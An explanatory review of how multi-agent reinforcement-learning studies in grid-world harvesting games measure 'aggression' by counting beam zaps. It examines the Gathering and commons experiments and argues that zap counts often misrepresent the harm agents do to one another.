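# Beam and Zap Counts as Measures of Aggression in Grid-World Games

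## The games, the beam and what is counted

Researchers use grid-world games, simple computer games played on a board of squares, to study how artificial agents behave toward one another. In many of these games, a player can fire a beam that takes a rival out of play for a while. Several research groups have counted the shots and called the count aggression. The practice began with *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017). In their two-player apple-picking game, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when removed rivals stayed away for longer. The practice continues in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, by Gao and Ventresca (2026), which defines an agent's "individual aggressiveness" as the number of times it chooses the fire action in one episode.

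A zap is one use of the beam action, whether or not it hits anyone. Zaps are easy to count because the software running the game already has access to every action. Whether the count tracks the damage players do to each other depends a good deal on the rules.

### The board and the players

*DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes an engine for such games, in which pieces move around a board much like chess pieces. Each piece has a position and faces north, east, south or west. At each time step, every player picks one action.

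HarvestPatch is a typical example. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players share a board of 35 by 35 squares for an episode of 1,000 steps. A player earns one point for each apple it walks onto and can't earn points any other way. It can stand still, move in four directions, turn left or right, or fire the beam. It sees only 11 by 11 squares, about a tenth of the board: nine squares ahead, five to either side and one behind. The beam reaches three squares, so a player can be hit from behind and removed from the game by another player it never saw.

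Nobody writes the players' strategies by hand. In most of these studies the agents learn by trial and error to raise their own score, a method known as reinforcement learning. What they end up with is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. The 2017 agents each had a neural network that estimated, for the current view and each of the eight actions, how much reward would follow in the long run. After each action the training procedure compared the estimate with what came next and corrected it:

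Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount γ, 0.99 by default, makes later rewards count for less, so an apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 of an apple now.

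In this procedure, each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings and does not reason about what the other is learning. If such an agent comes to favour the beam in some situation, this means only that firing in similar situations has tended to lead to more apples later.

Agents also fire the beam while exploring. An agent must sometimes act at random to discover what its actions do, and Leibo and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100 per cent to 10 per cent over the course of training. With eight actions available, an agent acting entirely at random fires on one step in eight. Even at the 10 per cent setting, an agent whose estimates never favour the beam would fire about a dozen times in 1,000 steps, so some of the zaps in any training log are random.

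### The beam

In HarvestPatch, the beam extends three squares in the direction the player faces, is three squares wide, and stops at walls and other players. One hit tags the target, removing it from play for a 50-step time-out, after which it reappears at a random place. The shooter must wait four steps before firing again.

A player that chooses the beam action during the cooldown, the wait before it can fire again, stands still for a step. A log of chosen actions will include these failed attempts but a log of beams fired will not, so two researchers could report different zap counts for the same episode.

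The other settings vary from game to game. Gathering, the 2017 apple game, requires two hits for a tag. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), one hit removes the target for 25 steps, and the beam in the main run is ten squares long and five wide. That beam covers up to fifty squares, compared with nine in HarvestPatch, so a carelessly aimed shot is presumably far more likely to hit someone. In *OpenSocialJax*, by Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), language models play a harvesting game in which the beam covers only four squares and a player who is hit loses 12 steps.

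In all of these harvesting games, the beam gives neither player any reward. Guo and colleagues tell their language models this: "Nobody gains or loses points from a zap". The target's direct loss is time. The shooter also loses time because, as Perolat and colleagues point out, chasing and aiming take up steps that it could have spent on apples.

How much a target loses from a time-out depends on what it would have done with the time. A HarvestPatch player that has been picking an apple every five steps loses about ten apples during a 50-step time-out, but none if the orchard is already bare.

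Other games attach points to the beam, and games with the same name can have different beams. In an earlier HarvestPatch, used in McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, the beam took 50 points from the target and one from the shooter. The fire action that Gao and Ventresca count has the same two penalties. Their "aggressiveness" therefore counts attempts to take points from another player, which is rather different from removing a competitor from the orchard for 50 steps. In the grid-world Capture the Flag of McKee and colleagues (2022), a tag takes three hits, and the shooter earns points for hitting an opponent.

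### Cooperation as a property of policies

The harvesting games interest researchers because they contain a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) explain with prison terms in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. Two suspects who both stay silent serve one year each. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, both serve two. Each suspect serves less time by testifying, whatever the other does, but both serve less if they stay silent than if they both testify.

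In general, a two-player game of this kind is a social dilemma when mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also be tempted to defect. The temptation may come from greed, because exploiting a cooperator earns a higher reward than cooperating with it, or from fear, because defecting is safer when the other player defects.

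The suspects choose once, between two options, but a player in an orchard makes a thousand small choices, and no single step or turn is selfish by itself. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperativeness is "a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions". To apply their definition of a sequential social dilemma, a researcher collects one set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting, plays them against each other in every pairing, and enters the long-run scores in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if the table meets the conditions above. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) still describes cooperation and defection as patterns of behaviour over time.

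The 2017 proposal was to sort policies into sets using a graded measure of behaviour and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold cooperate, policies above the upper one defect, and those in between belong to neither set. For Gathering, the measure was the tendency to use the beam. This seems reasonable, because the obvious way to be selfish in that game is to remove the rival and take all the apples. But it also makes frequent zapping part of the definition of defection in Gathering, so the fact that defectors zap a lot is not an independent finding.

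The same reading does not apply to every game. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and an eaten apple grows back only if others remain in its patch, so a patch eaten bare stays bare until the episode ends. With three or more apples left, the chance of regrowth is 2.5 per cent per step, an average wait of 40 steps. With two left it is 0.5 per cent, and with one left it is 0.1 per cent, an average wait as long as the whole episode.

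The selfish move is to eat the last apples before another player does. This doesn't require the beam, so a player can defect throughout the game and still have a zap count of zero. To test their related game, Guo and colleagues told some language-model players to care only about their own score and others to care about the group. Neither instruction mentioned zapping, and the selfish players earned more at every mix of the two types.

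### Act, outcome and disposition

A zap is an act that may lead to an outcome, such as hitting another player (a landed zap), a tag or a time-out. It may also come from a disposition, a lasting preference for the other player to lose. Researchers have used beam counts as evidence of acts, outcomes and dispositions, but the counts are better evidence for some of these than for others.

Attempted and successful zaps can increase at different rates. Morri and colleagues recorded both in a small two-player game about cleaning a river. When their cooperative agents played copies of themselves, they attempted about 11,000 zaps over training and landed about 3,300, a hit rate of 30 per cent. Another version, paired with an ordinary learning agent, switched to a hostile policy when its partner's play fell short of cooperation. It attempted about 60,000 zaps and landed about 12,000, a hit rate of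 20 per cent. This version made more than five times as many attempts as the first but landed less than four times as many hits. The runs varied widely, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the size of the effect clearly depends on whether attempts or hits are counted.

Dispositions are harder to infer from a log, but sometimes the designer builds one in, so it is already known. The hostile policy in that experiment ranks actions by the agent's own expected reward minus a weighted estimate of the other player's, so a loss for the other counts as a gain. McKee and colleagues (2020) similarly describe competitive preferences as wanting to widen the gap between one's own payoff and the other's, although the agents they trained ranged only from selfish to altruistic. The Gathering agents had no such term in their reward, so using the beam could benefit them only through competition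 over apples.

Some language models keep notes, which are another kind of evidence, though weak, about why they acted. In a mixed group of models playing the harvesting game of Guo and colleagues, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 identified a player that was stripping one patch after another and wrote, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." On its face, this note describes an attempt to stop the stripping, but a bare count would not distinguish those zaps from shots fired to seize the fruit.

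Psychologists include the goal of an act in their definition of aggression. *Inhibition of the Constructive Aggression Behavioral System (CABS)* (2026), a study of patients with depression, repeats a reference-work definition of aggression as behaviour meant to hurt or injure a living creature that wants to escape such treatment. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of clinical trials, likewise separates aggression from accidents by the goal of the act, not its result. It also distinguishes instrumental aggression, which serves some further purpose, from hostile aggression, which is triggered by anger.

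Leaving aside whether software can be a victim in the required sense, this definition counts a deliberate shot that misses as aggression, but not a random exploratory shot that hits. A zap count gives both the same weight. In the grid-world studies, "aggressive" and "aggressiveness" usually refer to the bare count.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) adopts the most widely accepted account of harm, in which an act harms someone who would have been better off without it. By this definition, tagging a player in an orchard with no apples does no harm, while eating the last apple in a patch that others depend on may do a lot.

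The table compares the usual measures, ordered from the act to the harm. Its last three rows are invented 1,000-step episodes for two players with the HarvestPatch beam. They assume that the target picks an apple every five steps when apples are available, and that its absence does not change how the apples grow.

| | Raw zaps | Zaps per step with both in play | Landed zaps | Time-out (steps) | Victim's lost score (apples) |
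|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Act | Act | Outcome | Outcome | Harm |
| Example of use | Gao and Ventresca | Leibo and colleagues (beam-use rate) | Morri and colleagues | Perolat and colleagues (peace metric, the average number of players in play) | Needs a comparison with play without the zaps |
| Wild firing, full orchard | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good aim, full orchard | 4 | 0.005 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
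| Good aim, bare orchard | 4 | 0.005 | 4 | 200 | 0 |

In the simplest case, the victim's loss is the number of zaps multiplied by the hit rate, the tags per landed zap, the length of a time-out and the apples the victim would have picked per step. For the well-aimed shooter in the full orchard, this gives 4 × 1 × 1 × 50 × 0.2, or 40 apples. If the other four factors stay fixed, the first column predicts the last, and twice the zaps should mean about twice the loss. Experimenters seldom keep those factors fixed, and the 2017 study deliberately varied two of them, the supply of apples and the length of the time-out.

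## The Gathering game: more zaps when apples are scarce

Leibo and colleagues trained separate pairs of agents in Gathering for different apple supplies and time-outs, then compared how often the agents fired. Their measure of firing has some problems. The best evidence of harm comes from another part of the study, which compares scores instead of shots.

### The experiment

An agent earns one point for each apple it picks. The apple returns after a fixed number of steps, N_apple, no matter how many other apples the agents have eaten, so they can't permanently deplete the apples as they can in HarvestPatch. The beam travels straight in the direction the agent faces. Two hits tag the rival and remove it for N_tagged steps.

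Each agent sees a colour image of the squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. It estimates values with a deep Q-network, which was small in the standard version, with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 units each. Training lasted 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

Leibo and colleagues varied N_apple to make apples scarce or plentiful, and N_tagged to change what they call the "conflict-cost". N_tagged sets how long a tagged rival stays out of the game. People sometimes describe it as how easy the rival is to hit, but the two-hit rule stayed the same throughout. A longer time-out makes the target miss more apples and gives the shooter more time alone in the orchard, so the "cost" falls on the target, not the shooter.

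Leibo and colleagues report firing rates only in plots, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size. Firing increased with longer apple timers and longer time-outs. The text describes policies as highly aggressive if they came from environments with low abundance "or" high conflict-cost, and as less aggressive if they came from environments with high abundance "or" low conflict-cost. Taken literally, this puts policies from an environment with few apples and short time-outs in both groups. The plot's caption avoids the overlap by linking aggressive policies to the combination of scarcity and costly time-outs.

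Tagging a rival gives the shooter some time alone, which helps only if the rival would otherwise have taken apples the shooter could have picked. Where apples were most abundant, they regrew faster than one agent could pick them, and the agents did not learn to shoot. Biologists who study how animals defend food start from a similar calculation.

Differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. If an agent's firing rate changed as it learned, it almost always went up.

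Some other simulations give similar but less clear results. *MAgent* (2017) presents a platform for games with very many agents and reports that, in a food-gathering game, agents rushed to the food and tried to kill each other when they came close. It did not compare different supplies of food. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) varied the crowding in a survival game. With 225 agents, they gathered food and left each other alone. With 630, the agents near the food still rushed to it, but those farther away began killing others. However, agents earned one point for attacking as part of a group and five for eating, so an agent with no food in sight had a reason to attack even if killing its victim freed no food. Gathering is the better test of scarcity because its agents had no such reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale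 Ecological Environments* (2025) reports fewer attacks per agent when each attack does less damage, which fits the time-out result.

### What the beam-use rate measures

To measure how often a policy tries to tag its rival, Leibo and colleagues counted beam actions and divided by the time in which both agents were in play:

beam-use rate = number of zaps ÷ number of steps with both agents in play

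The division is useful because an agent whose rival is away for most of the episode has few chances to shoot at anyone, and its raw zap count would make it look more peaceful than it is.

The numerator includes misses, which suits a measure of attempts but weakens the link with what happens to the target. A tag takes two hits, so an agent that hits half the time needs four shots per tag on average, while one that hits a fifth of the time needs ten. If both agents tag their rivals equally often, the less accurate one has a count two and a half times as high.

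The denominator causes a different problem, because it shrinks as time-outs get longer. Leibo and colleagues do not state whether they counted shots fired while the rival was out. If they did, longer time-outs can raise the rate even if the agent fires exactly as before. In an invented example, an agent fires once every 25 steps throughout a 1,000-step episode, whether or not its rival is there, and tags the rival four times. The rival never fires.

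| | Time-out of 25 steps | Time-out of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps in the whole episode | 40 | 40 |
| Steps with the rival out | 100 | 400 |
| Steps with both in play | 900 | 600 |
| Zaps with both in play | 36 | 24 |
| Rate, counting every zap | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Rate, counting only zaps with both in play | 0.040 | 0.040 |

If the count includes every zap, the longer time-out raises the measured rate by half even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. In general, if an agent fires at a steady rate f and its rival is out for a share d of the episode, the measured rate is f / (1 − d), which is double the true rate when the rival is out half the time. Counting only the zaps fired while both agents are in play removes the problem.

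This bias matters most for the finding on time-outs, because it would push the rate in the direction that Leibo and colleagues reported. Some of that effect could therefore come from how the rate is calculated, but probably not all of it. The denominator hardly shrinks for an agent that rarely tags anyone, so a peaceful policy would have a low rate at any length of time-out.

The finding on scarcity is safer. If the length of time-out is fixed, two agents that fire and tag equally often get the same rate, whether apples are scarce or plentiful. An agent that tags more has less time with both agents in play, so its rate has a smaller denominator. This could exaggerate a real difference between two agents, but it could not create one.

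Random exploration may also have added to the rates. If Leibo and colleagues left exploration at its final setting of 10 per cent while measuring, every agent's rate would be at least 0.10 × 1/8, or 1.25 per cent. They do not say whether they did.

A floor also makes differences look proportionally smaller. Suppose the beam has the highest estimated value for an agent on a share g of steps. With exploration on, the agent fires on a share 0.9g + 0.0125 of steps. If g doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the measured rate rises by only about 40 per cent, from 2.15 to 3.05 per cent.

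Exploration may not have affected the published rates much. If the rates had included random actions from the start of training, when every action was random, a peaceful agent's rate would have dropped steeply as exploration declined. But Leibo and colleagues found that when the rate changed, it almost always rose. They may have switched exploration off to measure the rate, or begun their comparison after most of the decline in exploration. In either case, random actions would add about the same number of zaps in every orchard, so they could not explain why scarcity raised the rate.

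### From shots to scores

To test whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues filled in the two-by-two table of scores that their definition requires, known as an empirical payoff matrix:

| | Partner is peaceful | Partner is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A peaceful policy earns | R | S |
| An aggressive policy earns | T | P |

R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both are present.

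Leibo and colleagues played pairs of policies against each other, one episode at a time, until the average scores settled. They made a separate table for each combination of apple timer and time-out. Most of the combinations that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear as motives to defect.

Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear comes from the risk of being peaceful against an aggressive rival, which is worse than being aggressive too. According to Leibo and colleagues, two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one gets tagged but never tags back, so it never has the apples to itself.

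R − S is the payoff a peaceful policy loses when its partner is aggressive instead of peaceful. This is direct evidence of harm because it compares the victim's score with what it would have scored with a peaceful partner. The beam-use rate doesn't measure this loss. Two policies could fire equally often, yet one could barely affect its partner's score while the other reduced it substantially, and only the payoffs would show the difference.

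The published plots do not show R − S, but they do show the size of the fear motive, P − S. The two are related:

R − S = (R − P) + (P − S)

In any social dilemma R is greater than P, so the first bracket on the right is positive and the peaceful policy's loss is larger than the fear value on the plot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use as a textbook example, the payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, so fear is 1 point and the loss from meeting a defector is 3.

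It is less clear how much of this loss the zaps caused. The formal definition sorts policies with thresholds on a measure such as beam use, but the experiment sorted them by training environment. The peaceful set came from orchards with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the aggressive set from orchards with few apples and long time-outs. The aggressive set fired more, but an agent trained with scarce apples may also have learned to wait where the next apple will appear, or to get there first. These habits would also lose its partner apples, and R − S includes those losses along with any caused by zaps. Replaying the same pairs with the beam switched off would help separate the effects.

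One advantage of sorting policies by training environment is that the environment is fixed before anyone counts beams. If Leibo and colleagues had instead chosen the aggressive policies for their high beam use, some could have been included because of chance variation in a noisy measure.

Payoffs also matter because the target's loss from each tag depends on the supply of apples. In a hypothetical orchard with ten apples that each take 100 steps to return, the yield is at most one apple every ten steps, and two equally good agents get 0.05 apples per step each. During a 50-step time-out, the target therefore loses 2.5 apples, and the shooter can gain up to 2.5.

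Now suppose each apple takes only ten steps to return. The orchard can then yield one apple per step, which is more than enough for both agents if each needs four steps to reach and pick an apple. The target misses out on 12.5 apples during the same time-out, but the shooter gains nothing because it was already picking as fast as it could.

Agents have a stronger motive to tag in the poor orchard, but each tag makes the victim lose five times as many apples in the rich one. So if agents in the poor orchard tag five times as often, their victims lose the same number of apples. The higher beam-use rate under scarcity is good evidence of a stronger incentive to attack, but it doesn't show that victims lose more apples.

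### Foresight, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game the same and varied the agents' discount factor, amount of stored experience and network size. All three affected how much the agents fired.

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, probably because a tag brings no apples immediately but improves the chance of collecting them during the rival's time-out. With a discount of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, an apple 20 steps away is worth about 0.12 of an apple now, so aiming would seldom be worth the effort. With the standard discount of 0.99, the same apple is worth about 0.82. This effect requires no change in how the agent values its rival's losses.

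Agents with more stored experience, by contrast, fired less. Each agent learned from a replay batch, a constantly refreshed store of recent steps. The standard batch held 100,000 steps, equivalent to 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves dodging more than aiming, so agents become harder to tag. If this is correct, the firing rate depends partly on the intended victim's skill. An agent can fire rarely because shooting has stopped working, even though its incentive to remove the rival has not changed.

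The best-known finding is that agents with larger networks fired more. In a summary for general readers, Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents capable of more complex strategies tried to tag each other more often at every level of scarcity. Their explanation is that aggression is the harder skill in Gathering. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but tagging the rival requires following a moving target, lining up the beam and hitting twice. A small network may never learn to do this well enough for shooting to increase its reward.

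A second game in the study, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher per wolf if both are there. Hunting together takes coordination, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. Larger networks led to more cooperation in Wolfpack but more selfish play in Gathering, and in both games they favoured the behaviour that was harder to learn.

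Larger networks may fire more because they aim better, but this explanation remains partly untested because the study reports how often agents fired but not how often they hit. If the explanation is right, larger networks should have a higher hit rate. A better test would be to give agents a beam that aims itself. Small networks should then fire about as often as large ones.

Much of the press gave a simpler explanation. SiliconANGLE (2017) concluded that "a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive." HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* also tied aggression to the network's sophistication and did not mention aiming. ScienceAlert wrote that "less intelligent" versions left the beam unused, and that the system turns to highly aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression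 and cooperation* also described agents growing more hostile with computing power, but attributed this to the difficulty of aiming.

The paper does describe policies with a high beam-use rate as "highly aggressive", but the idea that the agents felt they were about to lose does not come from it. The agents received points for apples, and neither the reward nor the learning rule involved winning. "Smarter" is also a generous description of a comparison between two sizes of a very small network, although Leibo and colleagues encouraged it somewhat by suggesting that network size could represent "cognitive capacity". Most of these accounts also reported that the agents cooperated in Wolfpack, which should have made any general link between intelligence and aggression look doubtful.

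The experiment compared agents that had trained in different orchards, each with its own fixed timer for regrowing apples. It did not test whether an agent becomes more aggressive when it sees fewer apples. Several accounts nevertheless described the agents turning on each other as the apples ran out, as if this happened during a single game.

In the press, Loukides (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that the experiment tells us "nothing at all", since it is no surprise that a program fires lasers in a game that allows it. This is a fair reply to anyone alarmed by the shooting itself. But Leibo and colleagues had asked under which conditions agents learn to shoot, and few people would have guessed that a larger store of experience would make the agents more peaceful while a larger network made them less so. Loukides also observed that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient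 strategy for winning, which is close to what the study found, if "winning" means collecting apples.

More recent work on language models gives another reason to doubt a general rule about intelligence. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), language-model agents compete for a resource of limited capacity. More sophisticated groups did better or worse depending on the ratio of capacity to agents. The harm in that game was overload, and the paper does not count attacks, so it can't confirm or refute the Gathering result. It does suggest that the effect of greater ability depends on the game and on how scarce the resource is.

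### Later versions of Gathering

No later study appears to have repeated the original experiment and published comparable beam-use rates, though software for doing so is available. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open reimplementation in the style of Gathering, includes the maps from the 2017 paper and a demonstration in which a trained agent plays against a random one. It includes no results on beam use.

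Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, used a version in which apples return after 40 steps and two hits remove a player for 20. They objected that sorting policies by training environment requires a thorough understanding of the game and the ability to change it. They changed the agents' rewards instead. Each agent i learned to increase

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a · rⱼ

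where rᵢ is its own reward, rⱼ is the other player's, and a is the weight it gives to the other. For Gathering, agents with a = 0 served as defectors and agents with a = 0.5 as cooperators. Wang and colleagues then mixed the two policies in different proportions to obtain intermediate degrees of cooperation. When the mixtures played each other, an agent earned more by cooperating less, but the two together earned more if both cooperated.

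Wang and colleagues also trained a network to judge how cooperative an opponent was from a sequence of 40 to 70 game states. They report that the main sign in Gathering was how often the opponent fired. This supports the 2017 measure because their definition of defection rests on the reward, whereas the 2017 definition includes frequent firing, so the link they found between selfishness and firing is not true by definition. However, they do not give the number of shots, and the result comes from a game in which eaten apples always return.

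Some later games called Gathering have different rules. In the version described in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples grow back faster if there are uneaten apples nearby, and the supply can fall to zero. Players can then hurt each other by eating, as in HarvestPatch, so comparing zap counts between this game and the original would mean little.

In 2026, work on programs written by language models used the original apple timer again, and some of these programs never fire. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, uses a four-player version and points out that one program controls all four players, so they no longer compete as separate, self-interested agents. An absence of zaps in such a game shows successful coordination, but it is not evidence that a selfish agent would choose not to fire.

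The payoff test has also developed. Guo and colleagues compared selfish and group-minded language-model players. All five players ran on the same model with the same prompt, except for one item that assigned the role, and they took turns being cooperators. The two groups therefore could not differ in their training, as they could in the 2017 comparison, where this was the main weakness. The test used three runs for each mix of the two roles, so it is better at showing that a dilemma exists than at measuring its size.

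Classifying policies by their beam use, as in the 2017 work, has worked less well in other games. Gao and Ventresca trained groups of five agents in Harvest, a game where apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many other apples are nearby, and gave each agent a share of its network neighbours' rewards. The agents with the most neighbours were usually among the heaviest users of the beam and collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as cooperation, since these agents fired at players who were using up the apples that their neighbours depended on. In a star-shaped network, the central agent often failed to learn this behaviour. The outer agents then fired indiscriminately for their own benefit, and the group had the lowest total score of any network.

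A threshold on the number of zaps would put the protective and selfish agents in the same category. The count also depended on when it was taken, because many of the best-connected agents went through a phase of very heavy firing before settling at a lower level. That phase lasted until about 60 million steps, which is longer than all of the training in the 2017 study. The learning methods differ, so the Gathering agents may not have gone through such a phase. They also had less reason to fire protectively, because their apples returned on a timer whatever the players did.

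## The commons game: tagging that raised the group's harvest

In Gathering, eaten apples always grow back, so agents cannot permanently deplete them. Perolat and colleagues changed that rule in their 2017 commons game. Their agents depleted the apples during a period of little tagging, and the harvest recovered as tagging became more common.

### How the apples grow back

Twelve agents share the board, and each earns one point per apple. Each learns on its own, with the same kind of small deep Q-network as in Gathering. A single zap removes every agent in the beam's path for 25 steps.

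After an agent eats an apple, another can grow in its place only if there are apples within two squares. The chance of regrowth depends on how many there are:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 |

This makes dense patches far more productive. Twenty empty squares produce an average of two new apples per step if each has five apples nearby, but only 0.2 if each has one. A group that leaves more apples unpicked can therefore harvest more in the long run.

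On a small map where a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple, an agent playing alone learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. If it ate too much, it alone had fewer apples later. In a group, an agent that spares an apple may be leaving it for someone else.

### Four measures of the group

One agent's score is a poor measure of how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of the whole group. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps in an episode. Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects, and tᵢ is the average step at which it collects them. The researchers then averaged each measure over episodes.

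Efficiency: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T

Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability: S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ

Peace: P = (N × T − total steps spent in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one of the twelve agents collects everything. Sustainability measures how late in the episode the group collects its apples. A group that picks at an even pace scores about 500 if the apples last all 1,000 steps and about 250 if they run out halfway.

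Peace is the average number of agents in play. Unlike the beam-use rate in the Gathering study, it measures an outcome, time-out, and takes no account of zaps. For twelve agents and 1,000 steps, leaving aside any time-outs that the end of the episode cuts short,

P = 12 − (25 × number of tags) / 1,000

Forty tags therefore lower peace by one, whether the shooters needed 40 zaps or 400. In HarvestPatch, where the time-out is 50 steps, twenty tags would have the same effect. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the number of agents, which gives the proportion of time in play and makes groups of different sizes easier to compare. Neither version shows who did the tagging or how many apples the victims missed.

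### From random play to conflict

During training, the group went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

At first the agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found. Apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no benefit in tagging and soon learned not to do it, so peace rose steadily.

Some of that rise may have come from the training schedule, which reduced random exploration, as it did in Gathering. If nobody is in time-out, random exploration produces about 1,500 zaps per episode among twelve agents at the start of training and about 150 at the final setting. Peace would have risen even if the agents had learned nothing about the beam, though probably not by as much.

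By about episode 900, the agents had become good enough at finding apples to strip the orchard. Each harvested as fast as it could, so the apples had no time to grow back. At the height of this phase, the apples were gone about 500 steps into an episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random.

The agents did harm by eating, since each extra apple an agent took from a thinning patch earned it one point and reduced what everyone could pick later. A measure based on tagging would make this group look harmless, although its members were depriving one another of more apples than at any other time in training.

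*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games, treats over-harvesting and zapping as separate problems. In one test of its harvest game, two visiting bots zap the other players and harvest unsustainably. In another, the two visitors are "pacifists" who also harvest unsustainably. In both tests, the recommended response is for the other players to harvest with restraint and stop the visitors from depleting too many patches.

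From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability began to recover. Agents started tagging each other as they discovered that, when apples were very scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. They then gradually learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

The first part of this conflict resembles Gathering, where scarcity also encouraged firing. But in the commons game tagging spread to richer conditions, whereas the Gathering agents did not learn to shoot when apples were most abundant. The regrowth rule probably explains the difference, because in the commons game even a rival in a full patch reduces how many apples grow there later.

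### Fewer harvesters at a time

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at once. A tagged agent eats nothing for 25 steps, so patches fill up more and regrow faster. Frequent tagging kept the active population small enough for the orchard to support it.

The peace metric is the average size of that active population. If peace drops from 12 to 9, a quarter fewer agents are active at any time, on average. In this game, having fewer active agents reduces the pressure on the apples, so it would be odd to treat lower peace simply as a sign that the group is doing worse.

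To check the explanation, Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam helped preserve the orchard, but it doesn't separate the effect of having fewer harvesters from the effect of agents spending time aiming or driving rivals out of an area. An experiment that removed agents at random for 25 steps, as often as the beam had removed them, would test more directly whether having fewer harvesters preserved the orchard.

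A tag can raise the group's total harvest and still leave the tagged agent worse off. Suppose, for example, that a time-out makes the victim miss out on 2.5 apples but lets the orchard grow six extra apples, which all twelve agents share equally. The victim gets half an apple back, for a net loss of two, and each of the other eleven agents gains half an apple. If every agent is tagged once, each loses 2.5 apples from its own time-out but gains six from all the regrowth, so everyone ends the episode 3.5 apples better off.

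Each tag in this example harms its victim, but all twelve agents are better off than if nobody had tagged anyone. Counting only the direct losses from the tags would give a loss of 30 apples, even though the group gained 42 overall.

### Territory and walls

The example assumes that the tags and the extra apples are evenly spread, but in other experiments they were not. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, and that agent learned to keep the others out of part of the map. It moved around a smaller area than the others and collected more apples.

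The tagger generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory. The other eleven failed to organise sustainable harvesting and stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues compare the territory to private property, where an owner who can keep others out has a reason to spare apples because the owner will eat the later crop. They note that fishing communities have also dealt with shared stocks by dividing them into territories.

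This makes the tagger hard to classify by its zaps. They protected part of the orchard from agents who would probably have stripped it, but they also kept those agents from the best remaining apples. If the agents would have ruined that area too, they lost only the apples they could have taken before it was bare.

In another set of runs, all twelve agents had the beam. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples but different walls. On one map, the walls around each region left one entrance, on another they left three, and the third map had no walls. Inequality was higher where an agent could more easily keep others out. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time.

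That early advantage eventually faded on the basic map with single entrances. On a fourth map, also with single entrances, one region had more closely packed apples that regrew faster, and the other agents never caught up with the first to learn. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

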